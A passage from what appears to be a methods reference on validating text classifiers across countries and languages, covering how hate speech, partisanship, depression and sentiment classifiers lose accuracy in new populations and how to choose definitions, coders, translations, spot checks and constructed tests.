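The fall from 40 to 9.4 is mostly not due to country or language, because the academic datasets were in the same languages. It also exaggerates how much worse the classifiers were at recognising hate, because hateful texts are much rarer in the representative tweets. According to the Nigerian study, about 31 percent of texts in existing English hate speech datasets are hateful. Random guessing would therefore score about 31 on those datasets, but only about 0.7 on the representative tweets, where average prevalence was 0.7 percent. The fall does show that a score on an academic dataset is a very poor guide to how many correct flags a user will get on ordinary tweets.

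For each language or country, the next table gives the results of the classifier that did best on the representative tweets. This was an open-source classifier for German and Nigeria, and Perspective API everywhere else, even in Turkish, which it does not officially support.

| Language or country | Academic datasets | Representative tweets |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 |
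| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| Nigeria | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| German | 64.3 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| United States | 58.9 | 12.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | 6.5 |

Performance hardly fell in French but fell sharply in Indonesian, where the best open-source score dropped from 90.2 to 3.5. On the representative tweets, scores averaged 23.1 for the five European languages and 9.3 for the other three. For Nigeria, Perspective API scored 8.6 and the local classifier 30.9, so the advantage of Nigerian training data persisted on a fresh sample. That comparison slightly favors the local classifier, because the HateDay coding rules drew partly on the rules used to code its training data.

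Performance was surprisingly poor on English-language and American tweets, given that these are the best-studied language and country, and it was best on Indian tweets. Part of the reason must be the prevalence of hateful tweets, which was 1.7 percent in India, 0.5 percent in the United States and 0.2 percent in Kenya. The Indian and American scores are both about 25 times what random guessing would achieve. The Kenyan score is very uncertain because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

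Another explanation from Tonneau and colleagues is that public datasets cover the wrong targets. Political hate made up as much as 66 percent of the hate in German tweets and was common in American ones, but few datasets include much of it. In India, 41 percent of hate was religious, which datasets cover better. Across the twelve samples, average precision was higher where the targets in the datasets matched those in real tweets (r = 0.76). It was not significantly correlated with the amount of labelled data (r = −0.47, p = 0.127). Twelve samples are too few to separate the effect of matching targets from that of prevalence, but the result fits the Nigerian one, where a dataset about a single target was of little use.

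The false positives were similar across countries. Offensive tweets that attacked no group made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. They share swear words with hate speech and are between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common. Other false positives quoted someone else's hateful words, or differed from a hateful sentence by a few letters. Some were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the tweet they answered. The hateful tweets the classifiers missed were disproportionately about politics or gender, and the coders had disagreed about them more often.

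An outrage classifier could easily make the same mistakes. Someone who swears at a football referee in a tweet, or quotes an angry politician to mock him, uses the vocabulary of outrage but isn't necessarily expressing it.

The models in these tests are now old. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day on Twitter and added GPT-5.1, with instructions but no training examples. It found a large share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. No threshold gave any of the other classifiers both high precision and high recall, and performance was again worst in non-European languages. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better.

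Classifiers can improve only so much against these labels, because even a very careful reader would disagree with them fairly often. The coders' agreement on the three categories was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure for more than two coders) of 0.50 overall, 0.42 for English and 0.36 for Spanish. The definition of hate had also changed. The 2026 study followed Twitter's own policy, which protected groups defined by race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, but not by politics. Under that definition, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful on average, compared with 0.7 percent in HateDay, and the exclusion of political hate probably explains much of the difference.

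The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at labelling them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores, where about one tweet in 22 was hateful. The ranking is very useful to a moderator with limited time, but a researcher who counted every flagged tweet as hateful would greatly overestimate the number of hateful tweets.

### Political orientation and depression

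The rarity of hate speech affects classifiers' scores so much that it can hide the effect of changing the population. Two studies of Twitter users don't have this problem, because their categories were nearly equal in size.

By 2013 several papers had reported accuracy above 90 percent for classifiers that labelled American Twitter users as Democrats or Republicans. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, noticed that the users in those tests were mostly politicians or people who declared a party. They assembled three groups: 397 politicians, 1,837 politically active users who named a party or ideology in their profiles, and 262 ordinary users who declared neither but whose tweets gave paid coders enough evidence to label them. All the data came from the same five days in May 2012. They trained a classifier on each group and tested it on all three, using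 cross-validation when the training and test groups were the same.

| Trained on | Accuracy on politicians | Accuracy on active users | Accuracy on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active users | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Ordinary users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The classifier trained on politicians lost 25 points when applied to ordinary users, falling to 66 percent. One trained on ordinary users reached only 68 percent on them, so nearly all of the loss seems to come from ordinary users being hard to classify, whatever the training data. They rarely used hashtags typical of one party, and the topics of Democrats and Republicans overlapped by 61 percent, compared with 37 percent among politicians. A larger training set of ordinary users might have raised the 68 percent somewhat. On ordinary users, none of the three classifiers did much better than always answering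 "Democrat", which would have been right for 60 percent of them.

In the opposite direction, the classifier trained on ordinary users got only 54 percent of politicians right, barely better than chance, even though politicians are easy to classify. The two groups shared 9 percent of the features that best separated the parties.

Cohen and Ruths give a much lower figure in their introduction, 11 percent, for the move from politicians to ordinary users. They also describe the transferred classifiers as worse than random, but neither statement agrees with their table of results.

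Ten years later, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) observed in *Party Prediction for Twitter* that researchers seemed to choose among party classifiers arbitrarily, even though a classifier's accuracy can significantly change a study's conclusions.

In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether depression classifiers work on English-language Twitter users in other countries. They trained two kinds, a logistic regression and a language model called MentalLongformer, on each of two standard datasets. For the test, they gathered users from seven countries, including 267 whose posts disclosed depression according to human raters and 264 similar users whose posts did not.

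The four classifiers had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.92 on the datasets' own test users, between 0.58 and 0.68 on users from the United States, Britain and Australia, and between 0.26 and 0.56 on users from India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa. The first drop is hard to interpret because the category itself may have changed. The standard datasets identified depressed users by statements that they had a diagnosis, but the new data also accepted phrases such as "I'm depressed". The second drop is better evidence of a difference between populations, because the researchers used the same phrases and the same kind of rating in all seven countries.

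Most of the decline was in recall. The logistic regression trained on the larger dataset had a recall of 0.89 on its own test users, 0.76 in the three richer countries and 0.17 in the other four. Real classifiers have therefore done considerably worse than the one in the invented outrage example, where recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

A high score on the source data did not show which classifier would still perform well in other countries. The logistic regression and MentalLongformer, both trained on the larger dataset, had similar F1 scores on the source data (0.89 and 0.92) but scored 0.26 and 0.56 in the four poorer countries. The classifiers differed most in India, where three of them found between 10 and 26 percent of the depressed users and the fourth found 68 percent. The fourth classifier's F1 in India was 0.70, higher than its score in the United States. However, the Indian sample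 had only 19 depressed users and the Nigerian sample 15, so a single user changes recall by five to seven percentage points, and the results for individual countries are best treated as tentative.

Ali and colleagues also read some of the misclassified users' posts. A few people in the Philippines and Nigeria mixed English with another language, even though the researchers had selected users who tweeted mainly in English. "God" and "life" were prominent among the most frequent words in Nigeria and India, and "work" and "day" in the richer countries. Either difference could cause classification errors, but the researchers did not measure how many each one caused.

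### From party manifestos to parliamentary speeches

Transfer has sometimes worked fairly well. In *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts*, Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli (2021) fitted a logistic regression to 115,410 statements that trained coders had already sorted by topic, taken from party manifestos in six English-speaking countries. They applied it to speeches in the New Zealand parliament from 1987 to 2002. An expert who had coded New Zealand's manifestos then spent 52.5 hours labelling 4,165 randomly chosen speeches.

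With 44 topics, the classifier's accuracy fell from 53.8 percent on held-out manifesto statements to 41.0 percent on the speeches. With eight broader topics, it fell from 64.1 to 50.7 percent. Always choosing the most common topic in the speeches would have been right 19 percent of the time with 44 topics and 26 percent with eight. With 44 topics, the correct one was among the classifier's top three predictions for 65 percent of speeches.

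The classifier's accuracy was 41 percent, but people find this task difficult too. When Osnabrügge and colleagues had three more coders label 250 of the speeches, the coders agreed with one another about as often as the classifier agreed with the manifesto coders. On a small sample of 150 speeches from the US Congress, the classifier's accuracy was 44 percent with the 44 topics and 52 percent with the eight.

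The averages conceal very large differences between topics. For a single topic, accuracy is the same as recall.

| Topic | Speeches on the topic | Recall in manifestos | Recall in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 177 | 76.9% | 74.6% |
| Law and order | 158 | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Welfare state expansion | 368 | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| Political authority | 775 | 46.0% | 57.0% |
| Technology and infrastructure | 113 | 70.4% | 39.8% |
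| Freedom and human rights | 78 | 38.5% | 6.4% |
| Constitutionalism | 162 | 25.2% | 1.2% |

Recall for education and for law and order was almost as high on speeches as on manifestos. For political authority, which covers political stability and the competence of parties, it was higher on speeches. However, recall doesn't count speeches wrongly assigned to a topic. The classifier tended to put speeches it got wrong into the broad category of the political system, so some of those it labelled as political authority were probably about something else. Ten topics, all rare in the speeches, had a recall of zero. Constitutionalism was not rare, but the classifier missed nearly every speech about it. A researcher could reasonably use this classifier to study debates on education, but not debates on the constitution.

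The move was also easier than the change of genre suggests, because some of the manifestos came from New Zealand and parties discuss many of the same policies in both genres. The outrage researcher can't count on such overlap, since the classifier's training data includes nothing from the new country. Even within American politics, *The Congressional Classification Challenge* found it very difficult to transfer partisanship classifiers from one kind of political text to another. Classifiers transferred from the Congressional Record to the media with some success, but this varied by topic.

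In both studies, performance within the source domain helped to predict which topics would transfer. Across Osnabrügge and colleagues' topics, the correlation between accuracy in manifestos and accuracy in speeches was 0.79. They also measured whether the same phrases were associated with a topic in both collections, which requires no new coding. This measure had a correlation of 0.73 with how often the correct topic was among the classifier's top three guesses. When they kept only the topics above the median on both indicators, the average share of speeches per topic with the correct answer in the top three rose from 44 to 68 percent. These indicators are useful for discarding topics that are unlikely to transfer before paying coders, but they are less reliable for confirming that a topic will transfer. Technology and infrastructure, for example, was among the most accurate topics in the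 manifestos, but the classifier missed three-fifths of the speeches about it.

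## Defining the category and choosing coders in the new population

In the running example, the coders found outrage in 100 of the 1,000 target tweets. That number depends on who the coders were and what the researcher told them to count as outrage. If "outrage" meant one thing to the American coders and another to the coders in the target country, some of the classifier's apparent errors come from the change of definition. No statistic computed afterwards can separate these from the classifier's real errors, so the researcher has to settle the definition before coding starts.

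### One definition or several

A researcher who compares countries can use one definition everywhere (an etic approach) or a separate definition for each country (an emic approach). For outrage, an etic approach would apply the definition "anger or disgust at something the writer considers a moral wrong" in both countries. An emic approach would start from what people in the target country regard as outrage, which might include a cold, formal rebuke but exclude friends swearing about politics.

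Local definitions are probably better for describing a single country. But they can't be used to show that outrage is four times as common in the American tweets (0.40 against 0.10), because the two figures would measure different things. A shared definition allows that comparison if the measure is also equivalent, meaning that it captures the same concept equally well in each population. Even with a shared definition, the outrage classifier is not equivalent. It flags 380 source tweets and 140 target tweets, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, while the coders found a ratio of 4 to 1.

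Lind and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, favour a shared definition with local rules and examples. They imagine extending an American study of uncivil reader comments to other countries. The definition, which covers name-calling, profanity, racism and threats, could stay the same, but the words that count as uncivil would change. In Quebec, *tabarnak* and *câlice*, words from the Catholic mass, are strong profanities, while in France they are harmless. Dutch speakers insult people with diseases, as in *kankerlijer* (cancer sufferer) and *tyfushond* (typhus dog), and call someone a *pannenkoek* (pancake) to mean roughly "idiot". A codebook that listed only translations of American insults would miss these.

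Some evidence suggests that the abstract part of a definition carries over to new populations better than the specifics do. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in three of Singapore's language communities during the same year. The targets of hate differed most between languages, the way posts described the threat differed less, and the moral ideas behind them differed least. Language models supplied the labels and disagreed about how much hate there was, but labels from two of them gave the same ordering. For outrage, this would suggest keeping "a moral wrong" in the definition and letting local coders decide what counts as one.

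### Where comparability can fail

A comparison can go wrong at several points even when the category is well defined. Lind and colleagues divide the work into four stages and ask for evidence of equivalence at each.

At the corpus stage, the researcher chooses which texts to collect. The American study had access to every comment submitted to the *New York Times*, including those that moderators later deleted, but few other newspapers would share deleted comments. A translated list of swearwords also finds a different share of the relevant texts in each language, because Russian profanity is often sexual, German profanity tends to be about excrement, and Americans often abbreviate theirs or blank out letters. In the outrage example, part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.10 could come from how the developers gathered the American tweets.

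At the input stage, the researcher turns texts into units a program can process. Hebrew attaches prefixes, infixes and suffixes to a root such as "hate", and a simple program treats these forms as unrelated words. A step that is harmless in English, such as cutting off word endings, may not be enough in Hebrew. Lind and colleagues suggest checking whether a person can still recognise the meaning in the processed text.

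The process stage concerns whether the algorithm picks up the same meaning in each language. A classifier trained on Korean comments might learn to treat any comment with honorific verb forms as civil. It could score well on Korean comments that way, but English has no such forms, and the classifier would presumably miss a Korean insult phrased politely.

Finally, at the output stage, which most of this reference covers, the researcher compares the results with human coding, separately for each language and country, and reads the misclassified texts. Problems found at this stage often start earlier, so a researcher who finds low recall may have to go back to the search terms or the codebook.

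Published studies have seldom done all this. Lind and colleagues draw on a review of 854 text analysis studies published in leading social science journals between 2016 and 2020. About 45 percent of the studies justified the comparability of their samples across languages and countries, and 30 percent compared their results with other measures. Only 10 percent reported validating their modelling choices, and 5 percent discussed whether the way they prepared the texts made them comparable. Practice may have improved since 2020. Lind and colleagues concede that their full procedure is hardly practical for fifty countries, and suggest validating a carefully chosen subset.

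*Bridging Cultures in the Era of Big Data*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, proposes five types of equivalence for research on social media texts. They address many of the same issues.

| What has to be comparable | Lind and colleagues | *Bridging Cultures* |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms or outlets | Corpus | Source equivalence |
| The people who wrote the texts | Corpus | Sample equivalence |
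| The preparation of the texts | Input data | Input equivalence |
| The labels used for training | Process | Psychological-ground-truth equivalence |
| The results | Output | Model-performance equivalence |

The main addition is attention to how users differ. People in different countries use the same platform differently. In a comparison of ten countries, Twitter users in Indonesia and South Korea mentioned other users most often and those in Japan least often, which suggests that people used Twitter more for conversation in some countries than in others. Users also differ in age, sex and education, and *Bridging Cultures* recommends matching them on such characteristics before comparing them. These differences matter less for measuring how much outrage Twitter contains than for judging whether one nation is angrier than another.

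Besides comparisons of precision and recall, the five-type framework also includes a test of whether the measure relates to other variables as theory predicts. In one study of politeness, different words marked polite posts on Twitter and on Weibo, a Chinese platform, but polite posts on both platforms contained more positive emotion and less taboo language. That is reassuring, but a failed test would be hard to interpret. If outrage were associated with swearing in one country but not in the other, the measure might be faulty, or people might express outrage differently.

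### A Japanese sentiment tool

Hsu, Niiya and colleagues (2021) faced most of these problems in *Social Media Users Produce More Affect That Supports Cultural Values*. They wanted to compare the emotions in 55,867 tweets by US users with those in 63,863 tweets by Japanese users. For English they had SentiStrength, but it had no Japanese version. The program gives a short text one score for positivity and one for negativity, each from 1 (none) to 5. It uses a list of scored words and rules for things like negation, and adjusts the word scores to fit texts that people have labelled.

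The researchers adapted the program to Japanese instead of translating the tweets. They compiled a list of Japanese words with human ratings and tuned the program on tweets coded by native speakers living in Japan. In all, they used 3,481 hand-coded tweets to develop it. For the analysis, they treated scores of 2 as low arousal, such as calm or mild disappointment, and scores of 3 to 5 as high arousal, such as excitement or anger.

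They then compared the tool with the coders on a test set, using three categories (none, low, high) for each kind of emotion. Weighted F1 is the average of the three categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size.

| | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool | 53.8% | 52.5% |
| Average agreement between coders | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Share of tweets in the "none" category | 47.5% | 57.3% |
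| Weighted F1 of the tool | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 of one coder against the other three | 0.62 | 0.60 |

These results are modest. On negative emotion, a program that always answered "none" would have been right about 57 percent of the time, more often than the tool. But that program's weighted F1 would have been only about 0.42, below the tool's, so the tool does detect something. Hsu and colleagues point out that the tool's accuracy is higher than the 45.6 percent that the best models reach on a well-known English dataset, but that dataset has five categories instead of three, so the comparison means little.

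Their other checks are more informative. The tool tended to confuse the same categories that the coders confused (r = 0.97 for positive emotion and 0.88 for negative emotion). They also tested equivalence directly by comparing the tool's pattern of hits and errors with that of the English tool on 4,218 hand-coded English tweets. The patterns were fairly similar for negative emotion (r = 0.80) and less so for positive emotion (r = 0.61). Each of these two correlations is based on only six numbers, so neither is strong evidence that the tools are equivalent.

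The best check was to repeat the analysis of how common each emotion was in Japan, using only the coders' labels for the 3,481 tweets. The overall pattern was similar, so the tool's errors do not seem to have caused it.

US users posted more positive than negative content (47 against 31 percent of tweets), while Japanese users posted more low-arousal than high-arousal content (56 against 36 percent). Hsu and colleagues had expected both results, because Americans place a high value on feeling positive and Japanese people on moderate feelings. By contrast, Americans were most influenced by high-arousal negative tweets from the accounts they followed, and Japanese users by high-arousal positive ones. The hand-coded check did not cover this finding about influence, which therefore depends more on the tool.

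Surprisingly, about 52 percent of the Japanese tweets contained negative emotion, more than contained positive emotion. When the researchers read some of them, they found jokes such as "Grateful to be alcoholic! I drink because I am bored!" Self-deprecation of this kind is well regarded in Japan, so a tweet with negative words may not express a negative feeling. Building the tool locally did not settle whether "negative" was the same category in both countries, a question that arose only when the researchers read the tweets.

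By contrast, Cho, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, scored American tweets with an English word list and Weibo posts with its Chinese translation, giving each translated word the same score as the English original. This avoids the risk that two teams of raters use the scale differently, but it assumes that a word and its translation carry the same emotion. Cho and colleagues found higher arousal in the American posts, but they note that a Weibo word they translate as "hopeless" means being deeply in love. A translated list will misscore such words unless somebody who knows the usage corrects it. For comparing two countries, the locally built tool with a hand-coded check seems the safer design, though it costs much more.

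### Local coders or outsiders

Outsiders are often easier to hire and may already know the codebook, but they may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose 30 of the 50 outrage tweets that the classifier missed were sarcastic, and coders from abroad took the sarcasm literally. They would label those 30 tweets "no outrage", in agreement with the classifier. Their mistakes would raise measured recall from 0.50 to 0.71 (50/70) and measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.89.

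Coders' nationality may matter even when they know the language well. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Each country's label for a post was the majority vote of five coders. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0 percent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 percent for Australia and Britain.

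Some of that disagreement would occur between any two groups of five people. Lee and colleagues therefore drew groups at random from all 25 coders of each post and measured how often those groups agreed. On average, pairs of countries agreed 2.58 standard deviations less than the random groups, so nationality did make a difference. In the disagreements they examined, the usual reasons were different readings of sarcasm and coders' own views on divisive topics. The study recruited coders through one company in Singapore, another in the United States and a third in the other three countries, so some of the differences between countries may be due to differences between the companies' workers. The posts were also much more likely to be hateful than ordinary ones, and coders would probably disagree less on a random sample.

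Nationality is only a rough guide to how coders will label text. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) reports that Singaporean coders agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans. Coders from two Indonesian cities who worked on *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test sentences in Southeast Asian languages, disagreed over whether the ordinary word for "and" was too formal. Age matters too, and in *Who and What?* (2026), hateful words influenced older coders' labels more than younger coders'. Expertise can also make a difference. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had training.

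The outrage researcher should therefore look for coders who live in the target country and read its political tweets, and avoid hiring them all from one city, party or age group. The Nigerian hate speech study did something similar by choosing one coder from each of the four largest ethnic groups. Four people cannot represent a country, but they can catch mistakes that a more uniform team would share. Recording the coders' backgrounds also helps, because others can then see whose reading of the tweets the validation relies on.

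### Strict rules or the coders' own judgment

A researcher can ask coders to apply a codebook even if they disagree with it, or to give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets for hate speech.

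| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Short question and detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed rules greatly raised agreement, but a short definition did not. A researcher who gives coders only a one-sentence definition of moral outrage can expect mostly their personal opinions.

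Strict rules are better for validating a classifier against a stated definition, because a disagreement between coders then points to a careless coder or an unclear rule, and the researcher can fix either. Asking for personal judgments is better for finding out what people in the target country consider outrageous. Röttger and colleagues warn that doing this representatively takes dozens or hundreds of coders per text, and that a majority vote would discard the differences the researcher wanted to collect. They advise choosing one approach deliberately. A researcher could reasonably use personal judgments in a small pilot, to see where the imported definition fits badly, and strict rules for the actual sample.

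Coders can agree closely under strict rules even when those rules are not valid for the target country. Rules never cover every case, and the hard cases tend to cluster. In the hate speech dataset that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined, coders disagreed on 67.9 percent of the offensive posts but only 35.5 percent of the normal ones, and classifiers were over 22 percentage points less accurate on posts that divided the coders. The researcher should therefore keep each coder's label as well as the majority's. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests that coders also record which rule they applied to each text. If most of the disputed outrage tweets involve the rule on quoted anger, the researcher can then rewrite that rule.

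### Original language or translation

Translating the tweets into English would let the researcher use the classifier as it is and hire English-speaking coders. Chew, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Solutions for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis*, argue that machine translation is now good enough for many purposes. They used Google Translate to translate tweets in 16 languages into English and back, then compared the results with the originals. They report that preservation of sentiment and topics was adequate to excellent. On a third test, which compared numerical representations of the words' meanings, the translations did better than chance in 10 of the 16 languages.

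Back-translation can detect changes in meaning, but it can miss an insult that a literal translation hides. If a program translates the Dutch insult *pannenkoek* as "pancake" and then back as *pannenkoek*, the result matches the original, but an English-speaking coder has read a tweet about breakfast. Translation seems a reasonable choice for sorting tweets by topic. For outrage, coders should read the original tweets, even if the classifier uses translations. Translation errors will then count as classifier errors, as they should, because they affect the results in the same way.

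The codebook may also need translating. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines from the University of Michigan recommend combining translation with review and adjudication. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, has one group translate a document and another translate it back. The translators then discuss the discrepancies, and local laboratories suggest cultural adjustments. Cultural adjustment is probably the most important step for a codebook, because the examples need replacing more than translating. *SEAHateCheck*'s Indonesian coders found that word-for-word translations of English test sentences were often too long and sounded unnatural, and that some insults did not translate at all.

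### Linking the teams

If one team codes the American tweets and another codes the target tweets, an apparent difference between the countries may only reflect how the teams code. To separate the two, both teams need to code some of the same texts. Lind and colleagues recommend training all coders together and testing reliability across languages as well as within them. If the coders share a language, they can label the same texts directly; if not, the researcher can translate a random subset from each language into a common one.

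*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes one such arrangement for English, Urdu and Spanish. Each language had three native-speaking coders, and all of them attended a joint training session where they discussed insults such as the Urdu use of "dog". Bilingual experts then translated 510 tweets into English for every team to label, and the teams met regularly to resolve discrepancies. However, disagreement on translated tweets may come from the translation. A few bilingual coders labeling original texts from both countries would give a cleaner comparison, although people who know both cultures well may not read tweets as most locals do.

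The American developers may no longer be available, but if they have released their labeled tweets, the researcher can still have the target team label some of them. Where the new coders disagree with the original labels for outrage, they are probably applying the codebook differently, which could also explain some of the apparent loss of recall. The target team may also misunderstand American politics, so the researcher should ask them to explain their disagreements before drawing a conclusion.

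### Pilot rounds and blinding

In pilot rounds, the coders label small batches separately and discuss their answers, until new batches reveal no more problems with the codebook. Lee and colleagues also used their pilot to pick examples for the instructions, choosing posts that coders in all five countries had labelled the same way. Coders can learn the shared core of a category from such examples without adopting one country's view of the disputed cases. The examples don't show coders how to label those cases, however, so an outrage codebook would also need local borderline examples. The pilot tweets should stay out of the final sample, because the coders have already discussed them and will agree on them more than on new ones.

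The coders should not see the classifier's labels or scores, in the pilot or afterwards. A coder who is unsure about a tweet and sees that the classifier flagged it may go along with the flag, which would inflate the measured agreement between coder and classifier. The researcher should also shuffle the tweets, because sorting them by score would reveal the same information. Coders who label texts from both countries should not know what difference the researcher expects to find.

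## Spot checks before the full coding

Having several coders label 1,000 tweets takes days, and much of that work is wasted if the classifier is useless or the codebook has a gap. A spot check, which is a quick reading of chosen texts, can catch such problems first. One person who knows the target country's language and politics reads 50 tweets from each of four groups, which takes under three and a half hours at a minute per tweet. As in the full coding, a colleague should shuffle the 200 tweets and hide the scores from the reader.

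### Which tweets to read

Tweets with the highest scores should be the easiest for the classifier, so errors among them are a bad sign. These errors are also easy to learn from, because several often share a word or phrase. Finding no errors is much less informative. In the running example, only 50 of the 140 flagged target tweets expressed outrage. If those 50 also had the highest scores, the reader would find no errors in the top 50, even though the other 90 flags were wrong. Even reading every flagged tweet wouldn't show what the classifier missed.

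To find misses, the reader needs a random sample of unflagged tweets. In the running example, 50 of the 860 unflagged tweets express outrage, so 50 drawn at random would include about three of them. Three may be enough to notice a type of miss, such as sarcasm, but too few to measure recall. If the category were as rare as hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, the reader would probably find none, and the researcher would need weighted sampling, which the next section covers.

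Near the threshold of 0.5, even a good classifier is wrong about half the time, so the useful count is the number of tweets that express outrage, not the number of errors. If the scores are true probabilities, about 25 of the 50 tweets will express outrage. If outrage has become rarer in the way the running example assumes and nothing else has changed, about seven will. If nearly all of them do, the threshold is too high for this country. These tweets also help find gaps in the codebook, since many are hard for people too. But they can't reveal errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four language models label hate speech and report their confidence. One model reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its errors.

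For the last group, a native speaker lists local words likely to mislead the classifier, and the reader looks at both flagged and unflagged tweets that contain them. This might catch a case like the Hausa greeting that resembled an American slur. Reclaimed slurs also often mislead classifiers. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on slurs that members of the targeted group use without hostility, and one model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful. Reading the tweets can show that a word causes errors, but to judge how much those errors matter, the researcher has to search the collection and see how often the word occurs. This check also can't find misleading words that nobody thought to list.

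### Finding the words behind a prediction

The researcher can use the classifier to find more words for the list. In a logistic regression on word counts, these are the words with the largest weights. With a language model, the researcher can delete each word of a tweet in turn and see how much the score changes. If "That speech was wicked" scores 0.85 but only 0.20 without the last word, "wicked" accounts for 0.65 of the score. LIME, a widely used method, deletes many random combinations of words and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. With either method, the researcher can then rank words by their average effect over several hundred target tweets.

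A native speaker then goes through the top 50 or 100 words and marks those that don't express blame in the target country, because they only indicate a topic (such as a party's name) or mean something else there. These words go on the reading list. The native speaker also adds common local words for condemning someone that are missing from the ranking, and the reader looks for unflagged tweets containing them.

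Topic words deserve particular suspicion because a classifier can score well using little besides them. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested a crude rule on existing sexism data that labeled a tweet sexist if it contained a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress". The rule reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.73 because the sexist and non-sexist tweets in that data were about different topics.

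A sensible-looking list of words is only weak evidence that the classifier works. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) discusses a system for coding students' comments on a text, with one category for original arguments. A coder has to compare a comment with the text to tell whether its argument is original, but the system was instructed to look for certain vocabulary instead. Its accuracy fell when researchers supplied the text. Someone checking a list of the words it relied on might still have found them reasonable.

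### Constructed tests

A reader can find only the problems that occur in the tweets at hand. To test for a particular weakness, a researcher can write new texts or edit existing ones. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels, such as ten sentences that deny being angry.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the label alone, such as replacing one politician's name with another's.
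- A directional test makes a change that should move the score a known way, such as adding "This is a disgrace" to a tweet.

Invariance and directional tests don't need hand-labelled texts, so the researcher can run them on thousands of target tweets. These tests can uncover basic faults. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed the place names in tweets about airlines, the output of Google's commercial sentiment tool changed in 20.8 percent of cases. For the outrage classifier, an obvious test is to swap the names of American politicians for local ones.

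Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known set of constructed tests for hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate to list 59 abilities a classifier should have, then kept the 29 they could test with short, unambiguous English texts. Eighteen of the tests cover expressions of hate, and eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". They made most of the 3,728 cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five people checked each case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with the others from the same template.

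The table gives the percentage of cases labelled correctly by a BERT classifier trained on a standard dataset and by Perspective API, as of 2020.

| Test | Correct label | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 98.6 |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 15.6 |
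| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 3.8 |

Both classifiers distinguished hateful from harmless swearing, but neither could handle harmless sentences that contained a hateful phrase. Some newer models still have this weakness. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), three open language models mislabelled between 77 and 94 percent of the texts that quote hate to condemn it.

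For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native-speaking experts adapt the English cases to ten other languages. A classifier with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.73 on held-out Portuguese texts correctly labelled only 19 percent of the Portuguese negated-hate cases. Even after human translators had edited the templates for *SEAHateCheck*, the native speakers who checked it rejected about 5 percent of the cases as nonsensical because of translation errors or cultural mismatches.

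Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on these tests shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. HateDay showed that a model can score high on functional tests and very low on ordinary tweets. Wang and Song tested four models, all of which had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on hateful and harmless texts) above 0.95 on HateCheck. They then compared results on 421 templates in which only the named group changed. One model missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same statements about other groups. It labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful but not the same sentence about women.

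### Minimal edits and neighbouring concepts

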